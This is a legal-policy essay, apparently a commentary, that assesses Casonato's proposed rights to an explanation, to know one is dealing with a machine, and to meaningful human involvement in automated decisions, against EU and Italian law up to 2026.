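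Human judgment is opaque too, and a branch manager may not know why he distrusted the baker. But the law requires judges to give a public justification that a higher court can test, not to report what happened in their brains. Software has one advantage here, because the bank can delete the missed payments, run the application again and see whether the answer changes, which it can't do with a manager. This test wouldn't reveal the steps that Casonato asks for, but the baker would learn what to contest.

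### The right to know whether one is dealing with a machine

Before applying, the baker mentioned the hospital to "Giulia", a chatbot on the bank's website, which gave a sympathetic reply. Under the second right, the bank would have to tell the baker that Giulia is a program.

Casonato gives three grounds for a right to know whether we are dealing with a person or a machine. A machine could instantly send whatever we tell it to the cloud, where we lose control of it. We may feel cheated if we entrust our health, secrets or affections to a robot we took for a person, and may expect understanding it can't offer. Finally, not knowing may harm our dignity, at least in some activities.

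The argument about data is weak, since a human clerk would type the baker's story into the same computer system. The argument about misplaced trust is much better. If the baker thinks Giulia is a person, she may assume that someone at the bank now knows about the hospital and will take it into account, although the chat never reaches the scoring software. This argument also gets stronger as machines improve at imitating people, whereas most of Casonato's technical objections get weaker. It is compatible with Kahneman's prediction about robot carers, because people who prefer a robot can still choose one knowingly.

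In framing this right, Casonato treats the other party as either human or artificial. His wording doesn't cover an employee who pastes in replies from a chatbot, though by 2026 the baker might well be writing to one. People could also click past a notice, as they do with the consent forms he criticises. A notice would help the baker most if it also told her how to reach a person.

### The right to a decision with a significant human part

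The third right would let the person affected by a decision insist that a human take a real part in making it. It covers any public or private decision important enough that someone should check the reasons for it. Casonato bases the right on the idea that our peers should judge us, the errors and prejudices of algorithms, the difficulty of seeing how they reach their results, and the need to know who is responsible.

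Casonato's appeal to judgment by one's peers, which refers to the jury and Magna Carta, fits Italy poorly. Most Italian judges are career professionals chosen by competitive examination, as Article 106 of the Constitution provides. Lay members sit with professional judges in the court that tries the most serious crimes, but defendants have no general right to them. "Peer" therefore has to mean "fellow human being", and the English tradition adds little to that idea.

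Machine error is a better reason to keep a human reviewer, but Casonato limits it with the words "at least for now". It also depends on whether the reviewer corrects more mistakes than she introduces, and Kahneman would expect her to bring back noise, the inconsistency of human judgment. The system's opacity doesn't clearly justify a reviewer either, because she can't see inside it and can only accept the result or substitute her own judgment. Responsibility is the strongest reason, on the grounds already given.

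Casonato finds partial support in Article 22 of the GDPR, which had a predecessor in a 1995 directive. He fears that its exceptions ruin it, above all the one for explicit consent. But he leaves out the safeguard in Article 22(3), which would help the baker. Even if she consented by ticking a box, or the bank shows that automation was necessary for the contract, she can still ask for a person to review the refusal, and she can explain about the hospital. The exceptions therefore leave her with a right to human review, but only after the refusal and only if she knows to ask.

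A bigger weakness may be that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, this would let a bank avoid the article by having an employee approve each result with a click. Casonato's demand for a *significant* human role would rule this out, though he doesn't say how much involvement is significant.

By 2023 Casonato doubted that even a serious rule would work, warning that human oversight may turn out "formal and fictitious". Few officials have the skills to interpret a system that its own designers don't understand, and few will want to justify departing from its output. He borrows the French jurist Antoine Garapon's term *effet moutonnier*, or sheep effect, for the way people follow the algorithm and stop feeling responsible. Someone who rejected the system's output would need technical expertise, strong motivation and a willingness to take the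 personal risk. Because this would require a hero, Casonato suggests, half seriously, that we might speak of a "right to the hero".

In the baker's case, a loan officer who overrides the software will have to explain herself if the baker defaults, but nobody will ever find out if she follows it and turns away a good customer. Her personal responsibility is the best argument for having her there, yet it also makes her agree with the software. Casonato notes that the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act would give supervisors training, support and authority. These would help with the skills, but she also needs an employer who won't punish her for a reasonable override that goes wrong.

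## What has become of the proposals in law and in Italian legal scholarship?

Some version of all three rights now exists in law, spread across the GDPR, the AI Act (the EU's 2024 regulation on AI), the rulings of two courts and Law 132 of 2025, Italy's first general statute on AI. These provide most of what Casonato wanted on the right to know about the machine. They cover the other two rights less evenly, and whether those rights help a particular person can depend on when the software was installed.

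### An explanation

The baker has a better claim to an explanation than she had in 2019, because of a ruling by the EU Court of Justice in February 2025 (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk, and the customer asked how it had reached that rating. The court ruled that Article 15 of the GDPR, on access to one's own data, entitled her to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but the agency could tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

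This is close to the first right that Casonato proposed, but looser in one respect. Running the baker's application again without the missed payments would probably satisfy the Court, though it wouldn't reveal the steps Casonato wanted disclosed. The Court also held that a company relying on a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

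However, the GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions covered by Article 22, which are those based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer takes a real part in the decision, the baker may lose her claim to an explanation. Under the GDPR, Casonato's third right can therefore deprive her of the first, although he wanted her to have both.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* could close this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so it also applies when a person makes the final choice. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes credit scoring of individuals. The baker would be entitled to an explanation if the refusal affected her significantly and she considered it harmful to her health, safety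 or fundamental rights.

Article 86 would usually not help a patient. It covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, whereas software that reads scans is normally high-risk because it is a medical device. This gap is strange to someone who came to AI from medical law.

The baker does not benefit yet either. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, which should include Article 86. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that make a system high-risk, largely because the technical standards were late. These rules now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 86 presumably covers no systems.

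The baker may not be protected even after 2027. The new regulation exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market or in use when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs its scoring software in 2027 and doesn't significantly change it could stay outside the rules for as long as it keeps the software. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

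### A notice that it is a machine

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that supply chatbots to design them so that people know, by the start of the conversation, that they are dealing with AI. The law firm Cobalt points out that the omnibus did not change this duty's starting date, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. The bank's chatbot "Giulia" would need a notice saying that it is AI.

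The duty does not apply when a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that she is talking to AI. The scope of this exception is hard to predict. Chatbots sound more human every year, which should narrow the exception, but people also expect to meet them on every website, so a company could argue that the notice is unnecessary.

An employee who pastes in a chatbot's replies probably falls outside this duty, because the AI system isn't dealing directly with the customer. Article 50 separately requires suppliers to mark AI-generated content in a form that other software can detect, but the baker wouldn't see the mark when reading a message on her phone. Suppliers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

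Law 132 covers some of these mixed cases. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals must tell their clients in plain language which AI systems they use, and patients have a right to know when AI is used in their care. France's earlier bioethics reform of 2021, which Casonato cited in 2023, goes further and also requires doctors to tell patients what interpretation the system produced.

### A human part in the decision

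In December 2023 the Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by arguing that a decision was not based "solely" on automated processing (C-634/21). A bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the customer invokes it.

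The ruling concerns a score that one company sells to another. It doesn't settle cases where a bank employee approves whatever the bank's own software proposes, although the same reasoning seems to apply. The Court asked how heavily the lender relied on the score, and a lawyer using Casonato's third right would still have to show how much the person contributed to the decision.

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together, these articles keep much of what Casonato found useful in the European Parliament's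 2023 draft.

But these articles only require that someone *can* intervene, which is less than Casonato asked for. A bank might comply by having one trained employee monitor thousands of automatic refusals and step in when something looks wrong. The baker could complain to a regulator about poor supervision, but she couldn't use Article 14 to insist that a person help decide her application. Both articles are also among the rules postponed to December 2027 or August 2028.

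The omnibus also weakened organisations' duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Organisations now have to take measures that "support the development" of this knowledge, because the EU's legislators thought the original duty too burdensome, particularly for smaller firms. Casonato had quoted Parliament's stricter draft at length as part of the solution to the problem of officials who can't interpret the systems they supervise.

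Article 22 of the GDPR may also change. It now gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. A second omnibus proposal, listed in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* as a Commission text of 19 November 2025, would replace this with a rule that a company may take such decisions only under the existing exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

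The change of wording probably matters less than EDRi fears. Allowing automated decisions "only under these exceptions" still prohibits them in every other case, which is how the Court already read the article in SCHUFA. A smaller addition to the exception for automation necessary for a contract matters more.

Under that addition, automation could count as necessary even if a person could have taken the decision. The baker could then no longer argue, as she can now, that the bank has no need to automate because branch managers can decide on loans.

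EU governments, negotiating in the Council, have resisted part of the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council text that seemed to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, restores the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions and keeps the customer's right to ask for human review. Its preamble still appears to let a company automate a decision that a person could take.

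The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expects Parliament's position in February, with negotiations to follow. Article 22 remains as it was when Casonato criticised it until those negotiations finish.

### What Italy has added

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, addressed two of the three rights before the essay appeared. Schoolteachers had challenged a program that assigned them to posts around the country. It sent some of them far from home although nearer posts were free (Casonato and Violante, 2020, in *Forum AI & Law*).

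In April 2019 the court ruled (no. 2270) that the administration must make such an algorithm fully knowable and translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it. In a second ruling, no. 8472 of 13 December 2019, it added that a person must be able to check, validate or refute the automated decision. By the time *BioLaw Journal* published the essay six days later, Italian judges had accepted much of Casonato's first and third rights for decisions by public offices.

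The teachers' program followed fixed rules, so the ministry could have explained it. A large neural network would be much harder to explain. If the court still required full knowability, public offices might be unable to use one for decisions about people. Casonato would presumably accept that result.

Law 132 puts Casonato's distinction between AI that assists human decision-makers and AI that replaces them into statute in three fields. In health care, AI supports prevention, diagnosis and treatment, but the decision always belongs to the medical professional. In public administration, AI is a supporting tool and the official remains solely responsible for the outcome. In the courts, only the judge may interpret the law, assess facts and evidence, and issue rulings.

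The most interesting provision makes officials, on paper, as responsible for wrongly following software as for wrongly overriding it, though the first mistake is still easier to hide. The statute has no matching rule for banks and adds no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act, so it does little for the baker.

### Casonato's later work

Casonato and Violante opened *BioLaw Journal*'s permanent AI section in 2020, in partnership with a foundation set up by the defence and aerospace company Leonardo. Violante, a former president of Italy's Chamber of Deputies, chaired the foundation. Their introduction repeats much of the essay, including the phrase about knowingly uninformed consent, but is more pessimistic about the Constitution. They write that fewer than ten companies lead the field, and that holding them to Article 41's requirements of social utility and dignity seems a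 noble but unreachable aim. They consider the EU's instruments more effective and urge national authorities to use their influence while Europe is still making its decisions.

This is a considerable retreat from an essay that only months earlier had offered Article 41 as a framework for regulating AI. It was also a good forecast, since most of the rules that might help the baker have come from the EU.

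By 2023 Casonato had rearranged his list of proposals. He now treated the right to an explanation and the right to know that a machine is involved as new versions of an old right, informed consent. This is odd, given what he had written about consent online. Consent also implies that a person can refuse, but a notice on a chatbot doesn't entitle anyone to deal with a human instead. He cites the draft AI Act's transparency rule as support, but the "users" in that rule are organisations such as hospitals, so patients would have to rely on a separate article, which later became Article 86.

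Casonato argues that the right to non-discrimination also needs adapting, because even correct data can produce discrimination. His example is a system used in criminal justice that treated race as an indicator of danger because of the high proportion of African Americans in US prisons. He proposes human oversight as a remedy, but a supervisor who sees one file at a time may never notice a pattern across thousands. The 2026 omnibus is more promising because it lets organisations that use AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect bias.

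The right to a human decision now heads a list of four new rights. The other three weren't in the 2019 essay, and the first of them is a right to discontinuity. Profiling predicts what people will want from what they chose before, so it can trap them in their "historical self". Casonato wants people to be able to escape this, and his examples are holidays, meals, films and political news. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer the option of recommendations without profiling, though he doesn't mention it. The idea would have more force in lending, where old missed payments keep the baker from getting her oven.

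Casonato proposes a right to a human environment because people are rebuilding their surroundings to suit AI, with sensors in cities and automated homes. He fears that they may stop recognising the places where they live. It is hard to see how a court would apply this right, because he doesn't say how much automation would violate it or whom a resident could sue.

The last addition is a right to AI. Casonato argues that where AI makes a service faster and more accurate at little risk, people should be entitled to it, alongside human involvement. He suggests reversing Article 22 of the GDPR to establish this right, and refers to the right to share in scientific progress in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For Italian patients, Article 32 of the Constitution and the national health service would be a more practical basis. The right also brings him closer to Kahneman, because a patient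 who can insist that her doctor use the better software will want to know why the doctor overruled it.

### Influence

The similarities between these laws and the essay are weak evidence that the essay influenced their drafters. Casonato credits the idea of a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine to a March 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group included the same idea in its ethics guidelines of April 2019. Either document is a more likely source for Article 50 than an Italian essay published that December.

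Casonato credits the third right to the constitutional lawyer Andrea Simoncini, whose article *L'algoritmo incostituzionale* ("The unconstitutional algorithm") appeared in *BioLaw Journal* earlier in 2019. Simoncini calls it the principle of non-exclusivity, and also writes about knowability and comprehensibility. The Council of State used the terms "non-exclusivity" and "knowability" in its December ruling, so if any scholar influenced the judges, it was more likely Simoncini than Casonato.

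Casonato and Simoncini differ mainly in emphasis. Casonato turns the principles into rights that a person can claim, extends them to private decisions and links them to particular articles of the Constitution. Simoncini saw earlier how such rights could fail. He argued in 2019 that people tend to follow an automated system that was meant only to support their decision, because following it is so convenient. Casonato cited Simoncini's article that year for its principles, but took up this warning only in 2023.

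Antonio D'Aloia's *Il diritto verso "il mondo nuovo"* ("Law towards the 'new world'"), from the same issue as Simoncini's article, is a broader survey that includes the legal status of robots, which Casonato leaves aside. Italian scholars have ranked D'Aloia's and Simoncini's articles, along with Casonato's longer article of May 2019, among the fundamental contributions on AI. Casonato's December essay partly condenses his May article, so scholars have good reason to cite the longer one instead.
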